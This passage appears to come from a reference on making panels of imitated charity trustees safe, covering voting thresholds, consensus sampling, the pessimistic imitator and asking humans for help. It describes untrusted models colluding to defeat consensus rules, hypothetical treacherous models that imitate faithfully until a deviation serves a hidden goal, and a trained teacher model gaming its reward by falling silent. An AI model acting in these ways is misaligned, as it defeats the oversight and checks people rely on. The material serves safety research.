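Requiring eight approvals instead of ten lets through several thousand times as many bad actions, but they are still very rare. In return, the trustees have to look at about one good action in 87 instead of two in five. Unanimity also blocks a larger share of good actions as the panel grows. With the same imitations, it passes 85.7 per cent of good actions on a panel of three and only 35.8 per cent on a panel of twenty.

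The threshold also determines how much harm a few faulty imitations can do. Under unanimity, one imitation that always refuses blocks every action. If eight approvals out of ten are enough and two imitations always refuse, a good action still passes 66.3 per cent of the time, because all of the other eight must approve it. Two imitations that always approve are more dangerous. Under the eight-of-ten rule, they raise a bad action's chance of passing from about 4 in 10 million to about 2 in 100,000. With the same two imitations, the chance under unanimity would be 1 in 100 million.

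The foundation has only three trustees, so it has fewer thresholds to choose from. Requiring all three approvals passes 85.7 per cent of good actions and 0.1 per cent of bad ones. Requiring two approvals passes 99.3 per cent of good actions and 2.8 per cent of bad ones. Letting through one bad payment in 36 is probably too many, so a panel of three has to either require unanimity, which blocks about one good action in seven, or find more people to imitate.

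All of these figures assume that votes are independent, which is not true of real panels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the votes of AI juries are not independent and that majority voting does not reliably improve them.

Researchers who let several language models discuss a question use similar rules. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) distinguishes three consensus rules, majority (more than 50 per cent), supermajority (more than 66 per cent) and unanimity, from voting, in which the models choose among several proposed answers. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) compares such rules on a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. Consensus rules did better on the unanswerable questions, and voting did better on the rest. This fits the idea that requiring agreement is most useful when the right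 response is not to answer, although these models could talk to each other and the foundation's imitations so far cannot.

If the members of a panel tend to approve too much, a simple majority is too lenient. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority of the 14 checkers caught 19.2 per cent of the invalid feedback. When four rejections were enough to reject an item, the panel caught 30.9 per cent and still accepted 95.5 per cent of the valid feedback. Even then, it missed about seven in ten invalid items. The researchers also needed human labels to find that four was the best number. The foundation would likewise need past requests for which it knows the right decision.

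If all 14 checkers vote, blocking a request at four vetoes is the same as requiring eleven approvals. But nearly 10 per cent of the checkers' verdicts were missing or unusable. Counting vetoes treats these verdicts as approvals, while counting approvals treats them as vetoes. Jain and colleagues got better results from counting vetoes, since few items in their data were invalid. The foundation should count approvals, because a missing vote then sends the request to a trustee instead of letting the money go out.

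### Combining probabilities

Voting discards how strongly each imitation leans toward an action. Suppose a parish asks for money to repair its roof, and the imitations give the probabilities in the first three rows below. The other rows show the results of applying three simple rules to these probabilities.

| | Pay | Hold | Refuse | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's imitation | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
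| Ben's imitation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Carla's imitation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Median | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Averaging the predictions amounts to picking one imitation at random and doing what it would do. This rule always produces an action, and with three imitations, a single faulty one determines a third of the decisions.

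The median rule takes the middle probability for each action, here 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. These add up to 0.9, so the rule divides each by 0.9 to make them sum to 1. A single extreme imitation has little effect on the result. This helps if Carla's imitation is refusing because of a copying error, since the chance of a wrong refusal drops from 0.37 to 0.11. But if Carla's imitation is the only one to have detected that the roofer's bank details are suspicious, the median rule still pays with probability 0.67, which is even worse than the average.

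The minimum rule gives each action the lowest probability that any of the imitations assigns it. The three minimums add up to 0.20, which is the overlap of the three policies. The rule acts with probability 0.20 and otherwise abstains, so a trustee sees the request four times in five. The rule pays with probability 0.05, and it never takes an action more often than the imitation least likely to take it would. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda use a similar minimum over several possible models of one person, but for a different purpose.

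When the minimum rule does act on this request, it oddly refuses half the time, although Ana's and Ben's imitations both assign refusal a low probability. The rule makes more sense when the imitations nearly agree and the overlap is close to 1, so the foundation could reasonably require a trustee to decide whenever the overlap is below, say, 0.9.

Earlier systems that modelled several people mostly used averages and medians. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model on about 108,000 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity. The model predicted how each person would rate a new comment with an average error of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a model that gave one answer for everyone. A moderator decides what kinds of people should sit on a jury of, for example, twelve. The system draws many juries that fit this description,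 takes a majority vote or an average within each, and returns the verdict of the median jury.

Gordon and colleagues point out that this makes the result robust to mistakes about a few jurors, but less robust to mistakes that affect most of them. The system always gives a verdict, but it also shows how many of the juries agreed with the verdict, and an operator could make it abstain when that number falls below a threshold.

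In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a system that either predicts which of two texts people would prefer or abstains. For each of five annotators, they showed a language model five examples of that annotator's choices and had it predict which text the annotator would prefer. They then averaged the five predictions. The system answers only if the average for one text is above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers used 500 cases that humans had already judged. They started with a very strict value and lowered it for as long as they could be statistically confident that the system would disagree with the human majority in no more than a chosen share of its answers.

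The system used three models in turn, passing a case to a stronger one when a weaker one was unsure. With a target of 90 per cent agreement on a set of summaries, it answered 55.7 per cent of the cases, and it met the target in 90.8 per cent of 1,000 random divisions of the data. The foundation could set a threshold in the same way, but the guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the 500, so it would not cover a kind of fraud that first appeared the following year.

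Much of this success may not have come from imitating individuals. Jung and colleagues repeated the procedure with random labels in place of the annotators' real choices. They measured calibration error, the average gap between the system's confidence and how often it was right. For GPT-4-turbo on one dataset, the error was 0.217 with the model's ordinary confidence, 0.113 with random annotators and 0.095 with real ones. On the other, it was 0.196, 0.079 and 0.039. About 85 per cent of the improvement on the first dataset and 75 per cent on the second came without any information about what the annotators preferred, so a panel can become more cautious in roughly the right places even if its members don't resemble anyone.

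An average can also hide a lone objection. If nine imitations give payment a probability of 0.99 and one gives it 0, the average is 0.89, which would pass many thresholds, while the minimum is 0. Hiding the objection is a serious defect when the panel is meant partly to catch what only one trustee would notice.

### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues designed consensus sampling, which lies between the average and the minimum, for AI models in general. Their main concern is harm that nobody could find by inspecting an output, such as a well-hidden flaw in a long program. The method therefore compares how likely each model was to produce the output and does not ask any model whether it looks safe. In the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) observed that a human cannot look at a picture of a cat and say how likely they were to draw exactly that cat. A generative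 model can calculate this probability. An output is suspicious if one model gives it a much higher probability than the others do.

The operator chooses k, the number of models; s, the number of them the operator assumes to be safe; and R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round goes as follows.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Find the probability that each of the k models gives to this output, and sort these from smallest to largest.
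3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Return the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. Otherwise start another round. After R rounds without a result, abstain.

In the parish roof example with k = 3 and s = 2, suppose the rule picks Carla's imitation and draws "refuse". The three probabilities of refusal are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The two smallest average 0.1 and all three average 0.37, so the rule accepts the refusal with probability 0.1/0.37, or 27 per cent of the time. A draw of "pay" has probabilities of 0.05, 0.6 and 0.7. The two smallest average 0.325 and all three average 0.45, so the rule accepts it 72 per cent of the time.

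The chance that a round returns a particular action is the chance of drawing it multiplied by the chance of accepting it. The average of all k probabilities cancels out, which leaves the average of the s smallest: 0.325 for pay, 0.125 for hold and 0.10 for refuse. Their sum, which the paper calls Z, is 0.55. A round therefore fails with probability 1 − Z, or 45 per cent, and the chance of abstaining after R rounds is (1 − Z)^R, which is 20 per cent for two rounds and 9 per cent for three.

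Two of the simpler rules are special cases of this one. With s = 3, the ratio is always 1, so the rule gives the average and never abstains. With s = 1 and a single round, it gives the minimum.

The chance of an unsafe output is guaranteed to be at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. In one round, the chance of returning a given output is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This is no more than the average over any group of s models, including the s safest. Summed over all unsafe outputs, the chance that one round returns an unsafe output is therefore at most the average chance among the s safest models. There are at most R rounds, so the total chance is at most R times that average.

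The argument works for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to list them in advance. Kalai and colleagues also prove that the untrusted models' influence is no greater than if they could pick one of R outputs drawn from the safe models or make the rule abstain. No other rule can abstain less without a higher worst-case risk, or lower that risk without abstaining more.

How useful the guarantee is depends on whether s is right. Suppose the parish's request is honest and Carla's imitation is wrong to refuse it. The two safest imitations each refuse with probability 0.1, so the bound on a wrong refusal over three rounds is 0.30. The actual probability is 0.17, compared with 0.37 for the average. Now suppose the invoice is forged and only Carla's imitation is right, so the foundation was wrong to assume that two imitations were safe. The two safest imitations pay with probabilities of 0.05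 and 0.6, so the bound over three rounds is 3 × 0.325, or 0.975, which is too high to be useful. Under the rule, the forger gets paid 54 per cent of the time.

The safe models also have to be very safe. Kalai says the method is of little use where models misbehave 5 per cent of the time, since a bound of ten times that rate guarantees almost nothing. The method suits harms that a sound model would almost never cause. If Ana's and Ben's imitations would each pay a particular forger one time in a million, the chance of paying the forger over three rounds is at most three in a million, whatever Carla's imitation does.

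### How consensus sampling did in tests

In one of two small experiments, Kalai and colleagues used strings of 64 random bits, with two ordinary sources and an untrusted one that always produced strings from an unsafe set. They varied the chance of an ordinary source producing an unsafe string between one in two and about one in 65,000, and ran 20,000 trials for each setting. As the theory predicts, the rule suppressed unsafe strings more strongly when the ordinary sources produced them less often, and more rounds led to less abstention.

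The other experiment used an image model and 30 prompts, such as a lighthouse in a storm. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and the third was untrusted. Its images looked normal but counted as unsafe. Picking a source at random gives an unsafe image a third of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling returned no unsafe images. It abstained on 37 per cent of prompts with one round, 23 per cent with two, 10 per cent with three and none with four.

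This was an easy test, which Kalai and colleagues call a sanity check. The untrusted source put all of its probability on its own images, so they were easy to single out. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped perfectly. Z is then one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 per cent, close to what the researchers found given only 30 prompts. With so few prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could also be as high as 12 per cent. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works as proved, but it provides little evidence about models that differ from each other, as imitations of different people should.

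### Where the guarantee runs out

The greatest difficulty is that even good models may have very little overlap on long text. Suppose two models write the same letter and at 500 points choose independently between two equally good phrasings. One model picks the first phrasing 60 per cent of the time and the other picks it 40 per cent of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 on a single choice but about one in 160,000 on the whole letter. If a third, untrusted model gives their letters no probability, Z is half the overlap on the whole letter. Even with 1,000 rounds, the rule would then abstain 99.7 per cent of the time, and the bound on the risk would be 1,000 times as high as for one round.

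Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and others that found very low overlap even between models trained by the same method. But they add that small differences of habit may not multiply as they do in this example, because a good model tends to continue with whatever conventions the first half of a text uses. They also suggest ways to increase overlap, such as having a small trusted model write the text with hints from larger ones, or using the larger models as "gatekeepers" that check the finished text.

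Short lists of actions avoid most of this problem. For yes-or-no decisions, in the paper's words, "agreement and overlap coincide exactly". The foundation can therefore use consensus sampling to choose among pay, hold and refuse with little trouble. With only three actions, it can also calculate every probability directly, so the rounds are only a convenient way to set how often it abstains.

But turning a long text into a yes-or-no question loses part of the protection consensus sampling was meant to provide. If Ana's imitation drafts a grant contract and the others approve it, the rule compares how likely they were to say yes, not how likely they were to write that contract. A harmful clause that they fail to notice will pass, just as it would under an ordinary vote. The guarantee then covers the verdicts, so its value depends on how well the imitations read contracts.

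The bound also applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose the safe imitations would wrongly pay one request in a million and the foundation uses three rounds, so that the bound is three in a million. If the foundation handles 3,000 requests an hour for 2,000 hours a year, that is six million requests, and the bound allows 18 wrong payments a year. The method also doesn't cover harm that arises only from many outputs together. For example, a hundred small grants to the same family might be harmful in total even if each one is acceptable, and no single decision would belong to an unsafe set.

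Finally, the rule is guaranteed to abstain rarely only if most of the models are safe. The bound on risk holds even if only one model is safe and s = 1, but the rule will then abstain every time if the other models give no probability to anything the safe model would do. If more than half of the models are safe and they overlap, Kalai and colleagues can limit how often the rule abstains. With three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, it abstains with probability at most 0.9^R over R rounds. This guarantee is still weak, because it takes 22 rounds to bring the figure below 10 per cent, and the bound on risk is then 22 times the safe models' own risk.

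### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs the same R rounds but records each rejected output and its acceptance ratio. If every round fails, it shortlists the rejected outputs with the highest ratios, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the n − s largest probabilities that the n models give it, then returns the output with the highest total.

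The change is partly a response to a weakness in the original rule. Untrusted models can cooperate by giving good outputs almost no probability. This lowers the average of the s smallest probabilities, so that rule rejects many good outputs. The last step of the new rule uses the largest probabilities, which the untrusted models cannot lower in this way.

The researchers tested both rules in 8,000 runs per experiment. They based the safe models' probabilities on the outputs of three Qwen language models and simulated the unsafe models by altering those probabilities. The share of runs that returned an output from a safe model, which the paper calls the "safe rate", was 82.88 per cent for the new rule and 20.39 per cent for the original. When the unsafe models cooperated, the rate fell to 67.90 per cent for the new rule and 1.45 per cent for the original.

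The new rule looks about four times as safe in these figures, or far more than that under cooperation, but the measure counts abstentions as failures. Subtracting the safe outputs and the abstentions from the total shows how often each rule returned an output from an unsafe model.

| | From a safe model | Abstained | From an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| New rule | 83% | 0% | 17% |
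| Original rule, unsafe models cooperate | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| New rule, unsafe models cooperate | 68% | 0% | 32% |

The new rule returned outputs from unsafe models about twice as often as the original. But when it answered, its answers were more likely to come from a safe model, especially under cooperation, where the original rule gave few answers and over nine in ten of them came from unsafe models. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* has therefore found a real weakness in the original rule. An operator who can pass abstentions to a competent human may still prefer the original, because it returned 16 outputs from unsafe models in a hundred rather than 32. The experiments recorded only which model an output came from, not whether the output was harmful.

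The guarantee also becomes weaker, because the bound on the risk gains an extra term equal to (1 − Z)^R multiplied by the chance that the last step returns something unsafe. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* argues that this term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true if Z is reasonably large. For the parish roof with three rounds, the term is at most 0.09, but with the 500-phrase letter almost every run would reach the last step, so the term would be nearly as large as the risk of that step.

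The last step can also produce strange results on a small panel. Suppose three rounds on the parish roof fail after drawing refuse, refuse and pay. The shortlist contains pay and one of the refusals. With three imitations and s = 2, the rule compares only the largest probability that any imitation gives each action, which is 0.7 for pay and 0.9 for refuse. It selects refuse because Carla's imitation gives it 0.9, even though the other two imitations give pay a higher probability than refuse.

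A charity that wanted every applicant to get an instant answer might accept this. But it removes the most important step in the proposal to imitate several people, because requests on which the imitations disagree would no longer reach a trustee. The paper also describes a compromise in which the rule flips a coin after R failed rounds to decide whether to abstain or go on to the last step. This would send about half of the unresolved requests to a human, but they would be picked at random, regardless of how serious the disagreement was.

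Both papers are about AI models in general, so applying their rules to imitated people is an extension. The proofs would still hold, since they need only a set of probabilities for each possible action. But "s of the k models are safe" would now mean that at least s of the trustees would act well on this request, and that their imitations are accurate enough to do the same. Overlap would also mean something different. Low overlap might reflect an honest difference of opinion between Ana and Carla, which more rounds would settle by chance. High overlap might come from a shared base model. The rule would then seldom abstain, but the foundation would have little reason to believe that two of its three imitations were safe.

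## Deferring when the system is unsure what a person would do

All of these rules use each imitation's probabilities without distinguishing a trustee's own randomness from the system's uncertainty about the trustee. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed an imitator of a single person that separates the two. It keeps many models of the person, acts only to the extent that the plausible models agree, and otherwise asks the person. It is called the pessimistic imitator because it underestimates the probability of every action.

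The imitator also learns while it works. Earlier guarantees for imitation learning relied on an environment that restarts, as if a self-driving system got a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda studied a setting that never resets, even during training. The foundation's situation is closer to that one, because it cannot get back money it has paid to a forger.

### How the pessimistic imitator decides

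The developers begin with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator. Each model is a policy π with a prior weight w(π), and the weights add up to 1. The developers also choose a number α between 0 and 1. The imitator then does the following at every decision.

1. It gives each model a posterior weight, w(π | h) ∝ w(π) × ∏ π(aₖ | hₖ). Here h is the history so far, hₖ is the history before step k, and the product covers only the steps at which the demonstrator chose the action aₖ. The imitator's own actions are no evidence about the person.
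2. It ranks the models by posterior weight and keeps a top set. The nth model stays in if its weight is at least α times the total weight of the first n models.
3. For each action, it finds the smallest probability that any model in the top set gives it, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator, who picks the action.

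Recall the newcomer who asks for 4,000 euros. Ben's records fit two explanations well, and a third badly.

| Model of Ben | Posterior weight | Pay | Hold | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts existing grantees | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Does not worry about small sums | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Never pays newcomers, holds half | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With α = 0.05, the top set contains only the first two models, because the third has 1 per cent of the total weight. The smallest probability that either of these two models assigns to each action is 0.05, so the imitator asks Ben 85 per cent of the time. An ordinary Bayesian imitation would average the three models by weight and pay with probability 0.38, without asking anyone.

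Suppose Ben refuses. The imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to refusal, then rescales the weights to about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. The second model now falls below the threshold too. The imitator will not ask about the next such request, and will refuse it with probability 0.90. With α = 0.001 the imitator is more careful, because all three models start in the top set and Ben has to refuse five such requests before only one is left.

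If every plausible model of Carla assigns a 0.7 probability to her paying a borderline request, the minimum probabilities across the models are 0.7 for paying and 0.3 for not paying. These add up to 1, so the imitator never asks her about such requests.

### What the theorems guarantee

The guarantees assume that the demonstrator's true policy is one of the candidate models, with prior weight w. Theorem 2 then gives a probability of at least 1 − α/w that the true model never leaves the top set. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, this probability is at least 99.9 per cent.

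The reciprocal of the true model's posterior weight starts at 1/w and, on average, does not rise as evidence comes in, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. The true model can leave the top set only if its weight falls below α, which means the reciprocal has risen above 1/α, so the chance of its ever leaving is also at most α/w. As long as the true model stays in the set, it is one of the models over which the imitator takes the minimum, so the imitator never takes an action on its own more often than the person would.

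An imitator that always asked would satisfy this trivially. Theorem 1 rules that out by limiting the expected sum of θ³ over all time:

E[Σ θ³] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

|A| is the number of possible actions. The right-hand side is finite, so asking has to fade. The cube appears because a Bayesian learner's squared errors have a finite total on the data it sees, and this learner sees the person's choice only with probability θ.

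The theorem does not limit the total number of questions. For example, it would allow θ to fall as 1/√t. The imitator would then ask about 200 questions in the first 10,000 decisions and about 2,000 in the first million. The average rate would drop from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but the imitator would never stop asking questions.

Theorem 5 concerns whole histories, such as a year in which the foundation gives most of its money to one family. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda wanted a guarantee for events that people keep very unlikely, because a rise from one in a billion to 1 per cent is far more alarming than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent. They prove that an event stays unlikely with the imitator if it would be unlikely enough if the demonstrator acted throughout.

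The proof first bounds the probability of an action at a single step. The imitator takes the action itself with at most the person's probability of taking it. With probability θ it asks the person, who then takes the action with that same probability. The action's total probability is therefore at most (1 + θ) times the person's, and these factors multiply over a history. If θ is 0.5 for 20 decisions and 0.01 for the next 100, the product is 1.5²⁰ × 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 9,000. Along such a history, something Ben would bring about one time in a billion has a chance of at most one in 110,000.

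But the theorem has to cover unlucky histories in which the system keeps asking for much longer than expected, and this makes the bound very weak. Suppose the foundation has three actions, w is 0.1 and α is 0.01. Over 100 decisions, the theorem gives a useful bound only for events that Ben would cause with a probability below about one in 10^8,500. Assuming the worst case, θ = 1 at every step, gives a factor of 2 per decision, which is a better bound for any run shorter than about two billion decisions. Theorem 5 shows that such protection is possible in principle, but an operator could not use it to set a safety margin.

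The bound also requires what the paper calls fairness, meaning that the world responds to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it. If applicants appeal more often when they learn that a machine refused them, the bound no longer applies.

### The travel agency

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the method in a small simulation of the travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients. For each recommendation she specifies four features: vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities, and whether the place will look good in photographs. She has three clients, and for each client and feature she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her.

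A client quits when some other set of probabilities makes the recommendations more than 100 times as likely as the set the client wants. A client who always wants a Michelin star therefore quits after one restaurant without a star, while a client who wants variety quits only after a long run of recommendations in the wrong proportions.

With α set to 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator queried the agent about 487 times on average in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Only three steps in eight involve someone who needs a restaurant, so the queries amount to about 4 per cent of recommendations. At step 1,000 of one run, the models in the top set assigned one combination of features probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The imitator used the lowest of these, 0.11, although the most likely model assigned 0.22.

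This result is far better than the theory guarantees. If all models start with equal weight, Theorem 1 limits the sum of θ³ to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but over 32,768 steps the sum cannot exceed 32,768 anyway. The simulation is also an easy case, because the true agent was one of the models by construction and the way it chose actions never changed.

### What has to be true for this to work

The hardest assumption to meet is that one of the models matches the person exactly. Cohen and colleagues admit that this is infeasible in many settings and that a computational model of a person will always be somewhat wrong. Suppose Ben refuses to pay a supplier because he heard at a dinner that it is about to go bankrupt, and none of the models includes that information. They may all agree on paying, in which case the imitator pays without asking him. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that if one of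 the models is a good approximation of the person, the imitator would still avoid what that model avoids, but they have not proved it.

The developers also have to set α well below w without knowing w. Koen Holtman, commenting on Michael Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), gave an example of what happens otherwise. If there are ten billion equally plausible models and α is one in 10,000, the top set holds only 10,000 models, and the true one is probably not among them. If the wrong models all behave like the demonstrator until the same moment and then depart together, the imitator follows them. Theorem 2 gives no protection here, because α/w is a million. Cohen replied correctly that a small enough α solves this, but a smaller α also makes the imitator ask more questions. Since α has to be smaller than w, the bound in Theorem 1 grows with the fourth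 power of 1/w, so a prior ten times smaller makes the bound ten thousand times larger.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. A simplified version of his example has a million equally plausible models of Ben, only one of which is right. Each of the others makes exactly one wrong prediction, each at a different time. The imitator asks Ben whenever any model disagrees, and each answer rules out only the model that disagreed, so Ben has to answer about a million questions. The number of questions can therefore grow as 1/w, where w is the prior probability of the right model. Christiano guessed that for a real person w is below 2^(−10¹⁴), the value it would have if describing the person took a hundred trillion bits.

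Cohen agreed that the worst case is at least this bad and said his own bound was worse. But he found the example preposterous as a description of ordinary learning. Most wrong models are wrong about nearly everything, so an early answer might eliminate half of them, and twenty such answers would reduce a million models to one. The foundation could also train on a trustee's past decisions first and use the resulting weights as the prior, as Cohen and colleagues suggest in their paper.

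The remaining models contain a hidden planner and imitate Ben very well until a wrong prediction would serve the planner's goals. How many questions the system asks because of these treacherous models depends on their prior weight relative to the true model's. Christiano thought it would be unsurprising if the true model took 100 more bits to describe than an effective treacherous one, which would give the treacherous models about 2¹⁰⁰ times its weight. Cohen expected the true model to have the shorter description, because a treacherous model has to compute what Ben would do and also determine when to deviate. Christiano answered that a part of a program is not always simpler to specify than the whole.

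Cohen and Hutter later argued against one account of where simple treacherous models might come from, in which the shortest explanation of the data is a simulated civilisation that broadcasts human-like behaviour so that a predictor will rely on it, and then a well-timed mistake. They argue that the civilisation would have to pick our world out of a range of important worlds, and that a model that draws from that range directly is simpler because it can leave the civilisation out. This seems to me a good answer to that account, but it does not cover treacherous models that arise in other ways.

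Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, sketched a method that needs fewer questions, for yes-or-no decisions by a person who never acts at random. It assumes that the treacherous models have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true model has at least δ. The system adds up the prior weights of the models that have not yet made a mistake. It acts if one answer leads by more than ε, which is too large a margin for the treacherous models to have created, or if all the remaining models agree. Otherwise it asks the person. At first each answer removes about half of the remaining weight, and later each removes at least one model of weight δ, so the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. With ε at one in a thousand and δ at one in a million, that is about a thousand questions.

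Christiano accepted that this settles the number of questions for such people, but thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also questioned how much computation Kosoy's method would need, since an efficient learning system probably runs a single model most of the time, while hers might have to run ε/δ models for every decision.

Neural network training does not produce a ranked list of models. Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, argued in the same thread that training finds whichever well-performing model is easiest to reach, and that networks trained by the same process tend to behave very similarly. Kosoy hoped that training from many random starting points might yield something like a top set. Another commenter, Vlad Mikulik, worried that the top models might all make the same errors. Cohen conceded the point for neural networks and said he claimed a solution only for idealised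 Bayesian reasoning.

### Adding rewards to a cautious imitation

Even a perfect version of this imitator would be no more capable than its demonstrator. Cohen agreed with a commenter that if other kinds of AI can be superhuman, imitation will be uncompetitive. The usual remedy is to train a system for reward while penalising it for acting differently from an imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, which Cohen and three colleagues first released in 2024, shows how this can fail with an ordinary imitator.

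The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the system's probability of an action to the imitation's, averaged over the actions the system takes. Suppose Ben would never pay a certain forger, but his imitation gives payment a probability of 0.01 because the records don't rule it out. A system that always pays the forger gets a penalty of log(1/0.01), or about 4.6, but the penalty would be infinite if it were measured against Ben himself. The system can therefore exploit the imitation's uncertainty to do something Ben would never do.

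The paper proves that this problem is worst in new situations. After any event that has never happened before, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward for a roughly fixed penalty, however long the run. The penalty depends on how briefly the event and the reward can be described. A careful Bayesian imitation cannot rule out that the person switches to some simple new behaviour after such an event, and maximising a simple reward is a simple behaviour. More training data reduce the number of simple events that are still new, but extremely slowly.

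Cohen and colleagues had the language model Mixtral write both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained the teacher to get replies with a positive tone, as judged by another model, and limited its total divergence from the original Mixtral to 10 or 20 over the whole conversation. The teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and an empty reply scored a safe 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came early, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent added little more.

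A limit of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and it is hard to believe that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it chose the original model over the teacher with a limit of 10 about 85 per cent of the time, and over the one with a limit of 20 about 89 per cent of the time. The failure is mild and the system is weak. The experiment also did not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple, since silence would be simple whether or not it was rewarded. But it does show how little a trained system has to depart from an imitation to reach behaviour that the demonstrators would hardly ever show.

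The paper proposes using the pessimistic imitator as the imitation. If the true Ben is in the top set, the imitator gives each action at most the probability Ben would give it, so the penalty is at least as large as it would be if measured against Ben himself, and it is infinite for anything he would never do. The paper summarizes the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

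Cohen, Hutter and colleagues could not test the pessimistic imitator, because nobody knows how to compute it or a good approximation of it. They are reluctant to recommend using an ensemble of networks where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant explanations of the data. The system would still have to ask for help, and they expect it to be only "decently" superhuman. A commenter on a LessWrong summary of their paper argued that this approach would give up some useful solutions, since people can sensibly reward a system for curing malaria even if the cure involves steps that no person would have taken.

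### Guarantees without a list of models

Later researchers have kept the idea of asking for help but changed the rest of the approach. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) first prove that, without further assumptions, a system whose rate of asking fades to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor could avoid one with certainty. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda avoid this result only by giving the true model some prior weight, and their bounds become useless as that weight approaches zero.

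Plaut, Zhu and Russell replace the list of weighted models with two assumptions. First, advice about one situation is nearly as good in a similar one, with a loss of at most a constant times the distance between them. Second, the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that a system could learn if mistakes were harmless. Under these assumptions, both the rate at which the system asks for help and the extra chance of catastrophe go to zero.

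*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor, in a world where some mistakes are permanent. Learning is slow, however. If n numbers describe a situation, the total shortfall in reward over T decisions can grow as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). For n = 10, and ignoring constants, the bound on the average shortfall after a million decisions is still 53 per cent of its initial value. The bound falls even more slowly for larger n, and a payment request has far more than ten relevant features.

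Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply the same pessimism to harm directly. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote fails if that member is in the minority. It is safe to believe the member who predicts the most harm, because the true risk cannot be higher than that prediction. In their actual method, theories differ in plausibility, so the system looks for the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. If the observations are independent and come from one source, then after enough of them that theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true probability of harm. The result does not give the number of observations needed.

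### From one person to several

None of these papers imitates several people at once. The extension that follows is this reference's own, and its proofs are only sketches.

Give each trustee i a separate list of models and a separate top set Tᵢ. For each action, take the minimum over people as well as over models:

P(a) = minᵢ min{π(a) : π in Tᵢ}

The panel takes action a itself with probability P(a) and otherwise defers. If Carla's true model is in her top set, the minimum that defines P(a) includes it, so P(a) is at most the probability that Carla would take a. The same holds for every trustee whose true model the system has kept, so one cautious trustee is enough to limit what the panel does on its own. If Carla would pay a forger one time in a million, the panel pays him on its own at most one time in a million, even if Ana and Ben would pay him and the system's models of them are completely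 wrong.

Theorem 2 carries over to each trustee separately, as long as every answer recorded for a trustee comes from that trustee. For Carla, the chance that her true model stays in the top set throughout is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the model's prior weight. The argument for the penalty on reward-seeking systems also carries over. A system that stays close to the panel stays at least as close to every trustee whose true model is in the top set.

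This protection covers only what the panel does on its own. Suppose Carla would refuse the inflated invoice from Ben's brother-in-law and Ben would pay it. The panel almost never pays it and nearly always defers. If the invoice then goes to Ben, he pays it, so Carla's caution doesn't prevent the payment. The foundation needs to send deferred requests either to all three trustees or to someone other than the trustee whose vice caused the dispute, and it may not know which trustee that is.

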